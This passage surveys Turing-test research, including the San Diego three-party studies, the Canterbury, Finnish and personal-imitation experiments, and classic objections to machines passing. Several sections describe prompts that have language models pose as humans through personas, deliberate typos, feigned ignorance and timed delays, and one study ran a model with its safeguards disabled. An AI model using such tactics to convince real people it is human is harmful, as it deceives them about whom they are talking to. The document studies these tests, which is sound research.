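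A model's success depended heavily on its prompt. GPT-4 convinced interrogators that it was human in 50 per cent of games with its best prompt and 6 per cent with its worst, though the worst was used in only 18 games. Telling a model to make more spelling and grammar mistakes generally helped. ELIZA succeeded in 22 per cent of games, more than GPT-3.5 with any prompt. Interrogators recognised real people as human only 66 per cent of the time.

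In the next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen replaced the volunteers with 500 paid participants from the research website Prolific. Each person played once, either as a human witness or as an interrogator facing a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, ELIZA in 22 per cent and real people in 67 per cent.

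By the guessing criterion GPT-4 passed, since 54 per cent is close to 50. But interrogators said "human" to people noticeably more often than to GPT-4, and luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Suppose an interrogator met people and GPT-4 equally often and judged them at these rates. The interrogator would be right about 67 per cent of the people and 46 per cent of the machines:

(67 + 46) / 2 = 56.5 per cent

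That is a little better than guessing. Jones and Bergen think people scored low because of what interrogators now expect of machines. People are easy to recognise when the machines are poor imitators, but an interrogator who expects a good imitation will suspect everybody.

The published version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* added a second experiment, which used undergraduates as participants and gave the same prompt to a newer model, GPT-4o. The students judged GPT-4o to be human 77 per cent of the time and one another to be human 71 per cent of the time. Averaged across the two, their judgements were correct 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

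People seem to distinguish humans from machines more accurately when they hold the conversation themselves. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave transcripts of Turing test games to people who had not taken part. These readers were less accurate than the original interrogators, and they judged the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did the real people.

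### The three-party study

Jones and Bergen posted their three-party study in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it in May 2026. It began with two five-minute experiments. The first used 126 psychology students (average age 21), and the second used 158 people from Prolific (average age 39) to check whether the results would hold in a different population.

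Everyone played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as a human witness, so the machine's competitors were the same sort of people as its judges. In the four rounds as interrogator, a participant met:

- ELIZA or GPT-4o, as a weak opponent
- GPT-4.5 or LLaMa-3.1-405B with the minimal prompt
- LLaMa with the persona prompt
- GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt

Nobody learned after a round whether they had been right. No message could exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. Both prompts included facts that the human participants would know, such as the current psychology courses for the students' games and the payment for the Prolific games.

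Jones and Bergen chose these two models and the persona prompt after an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts. Picking the best performers in advance is legitimate because the main experiments tested them on new games. But the results describe some of the most convincing combinations the researchers could find, and a typical chatbot would do worse.

The two experiments produced 1,023 games. This is how often each machine won:

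| Machine and prompt | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69 per cent) | 111 of 147 (76 per cent) | 73 per cent |
| LLaMa, persona | 49 of 108 (45 per cent) | 90 of 139 (65 per cent) | 56 per cent |
| LLaMa, minimal | 14 of 53 (26 per cent) | 33 of 70 (47 per cent) | 38 per cent |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 18 of 65 (28 per cent) | 32 of 76 (42 per cent) | 36 per cent |
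| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18 per cent) | 20 of 73 (27 per cent) | 23 per cent |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 9 of 54 (17 per cent) | 18 of 71 (25 per cent) | 21 per cent |

The last column gives the percentages reported by Jones and Bergen, two of which differ by about half a point from those implied by the counts. They also report 445 student games, but the counts add up to 447, the number needed to reach 1,023. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusions.

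LLaMa's overall 56 per cent is a poor summary, because it averages the students, who picked LLaMa as the human slightly less than half the time, with the online participants, who picked it almost two times in three. If the groups were equally good at the task, a gap that wide would appear in only about two in a thousand such studies. Every other machine also did worse against the students. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students' shared background helped them. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online participants asked more about feelings and more often tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the choice of questions can't be the main reason, since the students were more accurate with every kind of question except one.

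GPT-4o scored 21 per cent in this test, far below its 77 per cent in the two-party test. It had a persona prompt in the earlier test but only the minimal prompt in this one, and it now had to compete with a person. Because both conditions changed at once, we can't say how much each contributed to the drop. In three-party tests by other teams, judges had also identified older models more than nine times in ten.

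### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered experiment to check whether five minutes had been too short. They gave 205 new people from Prolific fifteen minutes per game and did not let them finish early. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59 per cent) and LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56 per cent). ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17 per cent), so the interrogators could still recognise a weak machine.

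LLaMa had won 65 per cent of its five-minute games on Prolific, so the extra ten minutes may have lowered its win rate, though chance alone would produce a drop of that size about one time in nine. Interrogators who talked to LLaMa for longer in the five-minute games also tended to be more accurate, which hints at the same effect. GPT-5's 59 per cent is also well below GPT-4.5's 76 per cent on Prolific, but both the model and the time limit changed, and either could explain the difference.

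The longer games may have helped the interrogators, but they still picked the real person over LLaMa in only 44 per cent of games and over GPT-5 in 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours as a next step, which would be closer to the two hours that Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on.

### Failing to find a difference

Jones and Bergen applied the guessing criterion to GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. When a machine passes by that criterion, the interrogators may have been guessing, but the result doesn't prove they were.

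LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against the students, or 45 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true win rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 36 to 55 per cent. LLaMa passes because this range includes 50 per cent. But the range also includes 38 per cent, which would mean that students could pick out their fellow student 62 per cent of the time. 108 games are too few to show which of these rates is closer to the truth.

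The experiment could also have missed a modest ability to tell LLaMa from a person. If the students had really been right 60 per cent of the time, a study of 108 games would have failed to detect this about one time in three, and LLaMa would have passed in those cases.

The number of games also affected an actual verdict. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of its 76 online games, or 42 per cent, which is not significantly below 50 per cent. If it had won at the same rate over 147 games, the number it played online with the persona prompt, the result would have been significantly below 50 per cent and it would have failed. The smaller number of games may partly explain why Jones and Bergen describe the models with the minimal prompt as indistinguishable from people in the Prolific study.

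Students picked the human in 82 per cent of the games with ELIZA, which shows that the experiment could detect a large difference. But ELIZA is very easy to identify, so this result does not show whether the experiment could have detected a small difference between LLaMa and a human.

Statisticians have a more direct remedy. They decide beforehand how small a difference would count as none, then test whether the true rate is within that margin. With a margin of five percentage points on either side of 50, the whole confidence interval has to fit between 45 and 55 per cent. This would take about 385 games even if the result were exactly 50 per cent, and a machine that really was indistinguishable would need about 1,050 games to have a four-in-five chance of meeting this standard. LLaMa played 247 five-minute games with the persona prompt, in two groups that gave different results.

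The figures for LLaMa's student games also contain a small inconsistency. Jones and Bergen report a probability of 0.08 for a z-score of −0.961, which puts the result almost one standard error below 50 per cent. The one-sided probability for that z-score is about 0.17. Both probabilities are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so LLaMa passes by their rule either way.

GPT-4.5's result with the persona prompt is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on failing to find a difference. The model won 74 of 107 games against the students, with a 95 per cent interval for its win rate of about 60 to 77 per cent, and it won a larger share of its games online. Guessing would produce 74 or more wins in 107 games less than once in 10,000 experiments, so random clicking can't explain the result. A larger sample would only have made the finding firmer. GPT-5's result in the fifteen-minute games points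 the same way but is much less secure, with a p-value of 0.023 before correction for multiple tests and 0.05 after.

Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person, a problem Jones and Bergen discuss. Interrogators chose it over a real person 73 per cent of the time, so they were telling the two apart but getting the labels the wrong way round. Someone who knew about this tendency could choose whichever witness seemed less human and be right in 73 per cent of games.

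Jones and Bergen answer that people differ in the same way. If both witnesses were human, one might regularly win because of a livelier manner, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. On their account, an interrogator compares each witness with mental pictures of how people and machines type, and a machine can fit the picture of people better than many people do. This seems right for the imitation game, because Turing asked how often the interrogator would decide wrongly. But it means that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed in rather different senses. There is strong evidence that interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human, but only weak evidence that LLaMa was hard to tell from the students.

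### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk, for instance about the witness's day or job, in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 per cent. They asked questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent.

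In the three-party study, interrogators who asked about the weather or human experiences were among the least accurate. Kapor had expected questions about bodies and feelings to expose a computer, and the two-party test of 2024 seemed to support him, since interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen attribute the low accuracy in the three-party study to how much people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, which gives a language model plenty to imitate. The comparison between the two studies is only suggestive, because the models, the prompts and the form of the test had all changed. All these figures are also correlations, and interrogators who ask good questions may simply be better at judging answers to any question.

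Interrogators mostly cited style when they explained their verdicts. About 27 per cent of the reasons concerned the witness's language, such as a typo or a more "humanly" way of writing, and 23 per cent concerned how the conversation went. Many interrogators reported only a gut feeling.

The reasons that went with correct verdicts were more specific. Some were about how a witness handled questions, such as always answering with another question. Goostman had used that habit to get through its five-minute conversations, but by 2025 it had apparently become a warning sign. Other reasons were about ignorance, which was one of the more reliable clues in the study. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know".

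Expectations about machines sometimes helped ELIZA as well. Interrogators who chose it over a real person often did so because it didn't resemble the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". People used to obliging chatbots can mistake ELIZA's evasions for human bad temper. This may be why GPT-4o with the minimal prompt did no better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

In the public game of 2023, people who said they knew more about language models were somewhat more accurate, as were people who played more games. In the later controlled studies, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference.

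### Who deserves the credit for the persona?

With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 lost to the students nearly three times in four, and the persona prompt reversed that result. A sceptic can therefore argue that the researchers worked out how a convincing human behaves and the model followed their instructions.

The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* made the objection more strongly, reporting that the model passed only after the researchers deliberately made it worse by telling it to make typos and get maths wrong. Those two instructions come from the 2024 GPT-4 prompt, and Jones and Bergen don't mention them when they describe GPT-4.5's persona, though the general objection still holds.

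The prompts also took a good deal of human work. Jones and Bergen tried dozens of combinations on the public website, read the transcripts and verdicts, and revised the best prompt based on what they found. The resulting persona prompt drew on the results of thousands of games.

Besides replying that every program depends on human instructions, Jones and Bergen say that somebody could train the same behaviour into a model, so that it needed no prompt, and they don't think this would change what a pass means. They also argue that a model can't pass a three-party test through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the real people it is compared with. It might still fail for a superficial reason, they say, such as sounding like a customer-service assistant.

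The first of these is convincing. If a prompt and further training produce the same conversation, it would be strange to count one as the machine's own achievement and the other as help. Turing expected the programmers to prepare their machine for the game.

The argument about tricks is weaker. Beating half the human witnesses is harder when they try harder, and nobody had told them what a convincing human sounds like. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Nobody has reported that experiment, which would be cheap to run and would show how much of GPT-4.5's advantage came from those instructions.

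There is better evidence that a prompt isn't enough by itself. In the public game of 2023, GPT-4 reached 50 per cent with a prompt that took GPT-3.5 to only 14 per cent, though in just 28 games. In the main study, GPT-4.5 did clearly better than LLaMa with the same persona prompt. But in the controlled test of 2024, GPT-3.5 reached 50 per cent with a revised version of the 2023 prompt, almost level with GPT-4. Still, a model has to turn a general description of a character into suitable replies to questions that no one has prepared it for, whereas Goostman's creators had to write the replies themselves.

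A model that passes the Turing test with a persona prompt still counts as a machine passing, because the prompt is part of the machine. The pass does not show that the model could work out how to seem human without that prompt. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models perhaps lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". That was true of the models he tested with one particular minimal prompt, but later models may not need the help.

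### Why a model has to hide what it knows

A person typing for five minutes constantly reveals ignorance, usually without noticing. A language model has learned from text by millions of people, so it can discuss tax law, translate Swahili and balance a chemical equation in the same conversation. A human could do any one of these, but almost no one could do all three.

Suppose an interrogator asks ten questions from ten unrelated fields, each of which three people in ten could answer, and suppose that knowing one answer doesn't make a person more likely to know another. The chance that a given person gets all ten right is:

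0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

That is about six people in a million. A witness who answers everything correctly is almost certainly a machine, and the interrogator can tell this without knowing how machines work. The example is invented, and well-read people do better than this because people who know one field tend to know others, but a perfect score would still be evidence of a machine.

The GPT-4 prompt of 2024 described the model as not very knowledgeable, bad at maths and ignorant of languages other than its own. If the interrogator switched to a language the character didn't speak, the model was to say that it didn't recognise it or ask for English. This was sensible because switching languages had been among the most successful strategies in the public game. The prompt also called for very short messages, most under 30 characters. The software delayed each reply by roughly 0.3 seconds per character,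 because an instant answer would have revealed that the model was a machine, however ignorant it sounded.

Turing had foreseen part of this when he imagined a machine that pauses and makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. But simply acting stupid is not enough, because a witness who doesn't know how many legs a camel has will also arouse suspicion, as Goostman did with Scott Aaronson. The model's answers have to fit its character, which requires knowledge of what such a person would know. A 19-year-old American, for example, may be vague about the Treaty of Westphalia but should have heard of Taylor Swift.

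The models in the three-party study had not fully learned to imitate human ignorance. A witness's ignorance was one of the clues that most often went with a correct verdict, and it would not have helped interrogators if people and machines had shown it equally often. Most interrogators never looked for it, since only about one game in eight included a question about knowledge or reasoning.

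## How judges, language and length change the result

In the San Diego experiments, students and paid online participants in the United States chatted in English for five or fifteen minutes. Other teams have removed the time limit, changed the language, recruited experts or used computers as judges. Their results range from almost perfect detection to none. Few of these teams changed only one condition at a time, so it is often hard to say why their results differ.

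### No time limit, and a man to beat

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's text as closely as they could. Interrogators at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in 37 three-party games without a time limit. The team excluded computer science and philosophy students from these games because Turing wanted jurors who weren't experts. They also ran 37 man-and-woman games to set the pass mark, which nobody had done for Eugene Goostman.

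In the computer games, 36 of 37 interrogators identified the machine, while in the other games only 16 of 37 told the man from the woman. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed, and it would also have failed under the 30 per cent and guessing criteria.

The men won 21 of their 37 games, or 57 per cent, though with so few games their true rate could be from about 41 to 71 per cent. Because this range includes 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that experimenters could use 50 per cent as a pass mark that takes less work to set. If men elsewhere deceive interrogators about as often, GPT-4.5 met Turing's own criterion in San Diego, where it won 69 per cent of its games against students.

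The New Zealand team says it reached a different conclusion from Jones and Bergen "by not limiting the game duration". Its own data give this little support. Interrogators who took longer were no more accurate, although they made only one error in the computer games, too few to show much about duration. The median computer game lasted 12 minutes. Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute games, and both of their language models still passed. That length is within the 14 to 23 minutes that Temtsin and colleagues recommend when a machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

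The prompt is a likelier explanation. It told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a Canterbury student but to answer in formal language, make frequent grammatical errors and seldom ask a question back, a combination few students would use in a chat. It also told the model to wait before answering, but a model can't delay its own replies. Unless the surrounding software delayed them, their speed may have been another clue. In San Diego, even GPT-4o, a later model, usually lost to students when it had only the minimal prompt. GPT-4-Turbo would probably have done badly under either team's rules, so its failure doesn't show that following Turing's text makes the test harder.

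### Minutes and messages

The online game *Human or Not?* went to the other extreme in 2023. More than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats, each with either another person or a language model playing a character. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of games against bots. If they met people and bots equally often, they must have recognised about 76 per cent of the people:

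(60 + 76) / 2 = 68 per cent

The bots fooled players in 40 per cent of games, more than the 30 per cent Turing forecast, and in less than half the five minutes he allowed. They still failed by the guessing criterion, and with so many players luck can't explain the result. The game doesn't show how much the short time limit helped the bots, because every player had the same limit.

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), mostly concerns other tasks but includes a small live test that varied the limit on conversation length. In the version described in the 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, judges used a phone app to question a person and a machine, and the app randomly limited each game to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges were right every time against GPT-3.5-Turbo,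 even when the human witnesses tried to pass as machines. GPT-3.5-Turbo was poorly suited to the test, partly because its replies might identify it as an AI program when a judge raised politics or something dangerous.

The researchers then switched to Meta's LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. In 188 games of up to eight exchanges with 28 people, the judges did make mistakes, but became more accurate as the number of exchanges rose. This is better evidence that length helps the judge than anything from Canterbury, though the games were very short and the model was from 2024. People who only read finished conversations became only slightly more accurate with extra length.

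### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Before their experiment, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen registered a prediction that a language model would struggle in Finland. Training data contain far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. In earlier imitation games between groups of people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

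The experiment in *Cultural Competence in Context* took place in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. Each judge typed a question, which went both to another participant and to the model, then saw the two answers together and guessed which one was human. After at least three questions the judge gave a final verdict. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 wrong, and the researchers counted 3 as undecided because the judges had chosen the lowest confidence rating. The score is:

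(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

That score is close enough to zero for the model to pass easily under the registered rule, but 36 games are too few to measure it precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, which would correspond to judges being right between 35 and 68 per cent of the time if no verdict were undecided. At the low end, Finnish judges would mistake the machine for the human about two times in three, much as Americans did with GPT-4.5. At the high end, they would pick out the human about two times in three, and the machine would only just meet the 70 per cent limit in Turing's forecast.

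If Finnish judges could really pick out the human 65 per cent of the time, an experiment of this size would fail to detect that ability about half the time, and the model would pass. Segersven and Henttonen would have needed about 85 games for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The Canterbury experiment was no larger, but its result was so lopsided that the size hardly matters. The confidence interval for how often interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo starts at 86 per cent.

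The games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but participants judged one game while answering questions in another, and they asked only about five questions each. The fifteen-minute games in San Diego usually contained more conversation. The Finnish software also gave the model the length of the human's answer and instructed it to match that length. Both answers appeared together, so the judge couldn't compare their speed. These are reasonable ways to remove clues unrelated to language or culture, but they make the machine's task easier than in an ordinary chat.

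Using Finnish did not hinder the model enough for judges to identify it, but without a matching set of English games, the experiment can't rule out that the language made some difference.

The Finnish researchers also let the model write its own persona, telling it about the experiment and asking for a suitable prompt. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and avoids lists and constant friendliness. The researchers added only the instruction about length. After the San Diego experiments, Bergen had wondered whether models could work out for themselves what it takes to seem human, and by 2026 one of them could, at least when asked.

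Specialist knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than a smaller language. *Cultural Competence in Context* mentions a 2025 test among rock climbers in which a language model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor predicted this kind of failure. Judges who climb know what to ask about, while most judges in a general test don't share a specialist subject with the human witness.

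### Clues that stop working

Colloquial language often misled the Finnish judges. Sixteen of them treated it as a sign of a human, in a total of 23 rounds of questioning, and were right in 2 rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders tend to get local speech slightly wrong. But ChatGPT 5.2 got local speech right, and the human witnesses often wrote more formally than the machine.

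*Beyond pass or fail* examines this problem more directly by measuring which clues distinguish a machine's writing and which ones judges use. People and models answered questions about short stories in which characters lie, joke or misunderstand each other. Each judge compared one human answer with one model's answer and made a single choice, without chatting with either. GPT-4 had 1,904 judges and GPT-5 had 1,920. Neither model was told to seem human, and neither passed by the guessing criterion.

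The researchers first trained a statistical classifier on twelve features of the answers, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with about 93 per cent. People's ability to find the human answer fell much more. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means being right roughly 70 per cent of the time, they scored 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5.

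Length explains much of the drop. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, and judges correctly took a long answer as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were no longer than a person's, but judges still relied heavily on length. They made little use of GPT-5's denser punctuation and rarer typing errors, which did distinguish it from people.

Judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at spotting GPT-5's answers than those who used them less. They had stopped relying on length and paid attention to punctuation and typing errors instead. They did better only when asked which answer came from the AI, not when asked which came from the human. With GPT-4, how often judges used chatbots made no difference to their accuracy on either question.

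Judges as a whole scored 0.77 with GPT-5 when looking for the AI and 0.27 when looking for the human. This effect of the wording is odd, because every pair contained one answer of each kind, so finding one also identified the other. Nobody seems to have checked whether live interrogators would also do better looking for the machine than looking for the human.

In the San Diego three-party study, by contrast, frequent chatbot users had no consistent advantage, as *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) also notes. The two findings may be compatible. Daily users learn how chatbots normally write, and GPT-5 wrote its story answers in its normal style. A persona prompt is meant to change that style, which would leave experienced judges with little to recognise. This is a guess, but an experimenter could test it by giving the same judges a model with and without a persona.

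There is little evidence on how well real experts do. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts and found them better than other people at recognising a machine's responses, but no better at recognising a human's. The experts judged finished responses and could not ask questions. In another experiment, ordinary people practised on a few dozen verdicts and were told whether each was right. Their accuracy rose slightly afterwards, but not by a statistically significant amount in any task.

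The test changes even when its rules stay the same, because judges learn what machines sound like. When the machines then change, judges look for the wrong things for a while. A conversation that would have seemed obviously human in 2023 might look suspicious a few years later, or the reverse. To measure how judges are changing, researchers need a machine that doesn't change, such as ELIZA. It did equally well in both San Diego two-party tests that included it, but those were only about a year apart.

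Judges' experience with chatbots matters for forecasts that specify a competent judge. By 2029 the judges in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet will probably have years of it, which nobody had when the two men wrote the rules. That experience will help them most if it includes chatbots set up to pass as human.

### Captions, eye movements and computer judges

The main part of the *Nature Human Behaviour* study is far larger than its live test. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in three language tasks and three vision tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most of these tests, a judge saw one response, or one finished conversation, and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. These are the human judges' results in the preprint:

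| Task | Human responses judged human | Machine responses judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning a picture | 67 per cent | 46 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Associating one word with another | 58 per cent | 47 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Conversation | 66 per cent | 47 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55 per cent | 61 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Listing objects in a picture | 53 per cent | 63 per cent | 58 per cent |
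| Eye movements over a picture | 63 per cent | 50 per cent | 57 per cent |

Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the machines are close to passing, but the machines haven't passed by the guessing criterion. For captions alone, judges gave 22,680 verdicts, too many for luck to explain an average accuracy of 57 per cent. The eye-movement result is weak evidence about the machines, because people are bad at reading such patterns. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over the wrong pictures as a check, judges did no better than guessing.

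Judges who could only read conversations were right 57 per cent of the time, while those who asked their own questions identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. Reading may not be the only reason for the gap, because in the recorded conversations the two parties chatted about music or films and neither was trying to expose the other. Rathi, Bergen and Jones gave readers transcripts of real interrogations, and those readers did about as well as the original interrogators, though an earlier experiment had found readers less accurate. Having somebody ask revealing questions probably matters most, whether or not that person is the judge.

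Trained computers can beat people at this task. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers that recognised 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of machine captions. In conversation, a classifier did at least as well overall as people, although it was given a single sentence and they saw the whole exchange. But the classifiers had far more examples to learn from. When the researchers cut their training to the few examples that people had received in the feedback experiment, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversation. In conversation, the classifiers also did slightly worse than people on systems that were not in the classifiers' training data.

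Untrained chatbots have mostly been poor judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, a report by Agarwal (2026), says that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the chatbots wrongly labelled as machines, since a judge that calls everyone human will never identify a machine. In the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45 per cent and several of them labelled most conversations as human. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people into group chats with language models, and the models were also worse than the people at telling who was who. They missed a fairly plain clue, which was that the machines' messages were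 on average more than three times as long as the people's.

GPT-5 is an exception. In *Beyond pass or fail* it scored about 2, while people judging the same answers scored at most 0.77 on the same scale. Its score shows that there were detectable differences between the human and machine answers. GPT-4 had scored worse than people, and when looking for the human answer it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually the machine's. GPT-5 had an easier job than the chatbots in the other studies because it compared two short texts side by side, and the machine's text came from GPT-5 itself, with no disguise.

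### Imitating one particular person

To pass an ordinary Turing test, a machine only has to resemble a plausible stranger. Wellyanto and colleagues had a machine imitate a particular man in front of his friends. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with a person they know and with an impersonator of that person. When 30 people played the game among themselves, interrogators identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, so people aren't obviously good at telling a friend from a human impersonator.

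So that the machine could impersonate him, the lead author supplied 434,085 of his messages from a ten-year period, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The system searched the messages for relevant passages and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro along with the other material. Twenty of his friends then played. They chose the machine over another friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real man over the machine in 13 of 20.

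Neither result differs significantly from guessing. The machine's true rate against the friends could be between 40 and 89 per cent, and the interrogators' true accuracy when it competed against the author himself could be between 43 and 82 per cent. The machine passed in both comparisons by the guessing criterion, but the samples are too small to show whether it imitates him better than his friends do.

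The game was also easier for the machine than it sounds. The friends didn't know that a machine was playing, and when the researchers asked afterwards, only 6 of 20 said they had suspected one. The players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose the prize for that round by asking unrelated personal questions. A friend who wanted to expose the machine would have begun with those questions. The real author was also typing in two games at once.

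Even so, some friends noticed that the imitation was overdone, with too many emojis and the same greeting used three times. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which current methods failed to convince a person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. This experiment is more persuasive evidence that the task is harder when the judge knows the witness, and it supports the rule in the 2029 bet that judges must not know the human witnesses.

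### Which conditions make passing harder

The live tests give different answers under the two most common passing criteria:

| Test | Machine | Verdicts | Right no more than 70 per cent of the time? | No better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 36 of 37 right | No | No |
| *Human or Not?* | Several models | 68 per cent right | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, live test | GPT-3.5-Turbo | All right | No | No |
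| *Cultural Competence in Context* | ChatGPT 5.2 | 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided | Yes | Yes |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, against the author | 13 of 20 right | Yes | Yes |

The evidence is strongest that more questioning helps judges, because it comes from a comparison within one experiment and agrees with tentative evidence from San Diego. The slow Finnish games show that the number of questions matters rather than the time spent. Expertise probably helps too, but so far the evidence comes from experts who read responses and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

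Nobody has shown that machines find the test harder to pass in a language with fewer speakers, after a few rounds of practice, or under Turing's exact procedure. The experiments on Finnish and on practice were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the Canterbury games, which followed Turing's procedure, the choice of model and prompt could explain the whole result.

None of these teams had people who know how language models work question a machine continuously for hours. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. The Finnish team used ChatGPT 5.2, the best model its university's service offered in May. Longer and more expert questioning should favour the judge, while a better model should favour the machine, but we can't determine which effect is larger from results with weaker models in shorter games.

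## Arguments that no computer could pass

Several critics have argued that no computer could pass the Turing test. If one of them is right, every forecast of when a machine will pass is wrong. Shieber (2004) points out that someone can accept a different kind of argument, that a machine could pass without really thinking, and still expect a machine to pass.

### Two objections that Turing answered

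One objection is that a machine does only what people tell it to do. Turing took it from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions to originate anything".

Turing replied that Lovelace had described the evidence she had, which was no reason to expect every machine to be incapable of originating anything. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated a computer that originated something, if such a computer is possible. He added that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He suggested that people who think machines can't surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

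Turing gave his best reply later in the paper, where he discussed teaching a machine. He argued that the teacher will often know very little about what is going on inside the pupil, so the pupil's answers don't come from the teacher's orders. Language models fit this description, because nobody writes their replies.

Lovelace's objection would apply to any test, even a five-minute one, because interrogators always ask things that the programmers did not foresee. Language models have shown that it does not rule out a machine passing. Critics can still say that the models only recombine what people have written, but a witness in the imitation game needs to be no more original than most people. Turing suspected that people's original work may also grow from what others taught them, and he thought most human minds produce less than one idea in response to each idea they receive.

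The other objection is that people can't be machines because nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might turn on both. Stopping is probably safest, though it may cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that a complete set of such rules seemed impossible.

Some people argue that humans can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. Turing thought this argument might confuse "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts people know and can act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Only an absence of laws of behaviour would show that people aren't machines of some kind, and searching without finding any can't prove there are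 none. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. The program followed exact laws, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

This refutes the objection, which would otherwise have counted against a machine passing any test. But Turing's example also gives sceptics some support. If observers can't work out such a small program from its behaviour, they may never work out the laws of a brain, even if those laws exist.

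### Flugblogs, Flugly and a human life

The cognitive scientist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but argued that none could pass without having lived as people do. His argument has five steps:

1. Over a lifetime in a human body and a human culture, everyone builds up a network of unconscious associations between ideas.
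2. Typed questions can reveal this network, because people's answers depend on it even when they can't explain them.
3. Practically the only way to acquire a similar network is to experience the world as people do, since no programmer could work out the strength of every association in advance.
4. No computer will have such experience in the foreseeable future, although one that could fall off a bicycle and taste strawberries is possible in theory.
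5. Nobody can ban these questions without banning ordinary ones, because questions about jokes, analogies or categories draw on the same associations.

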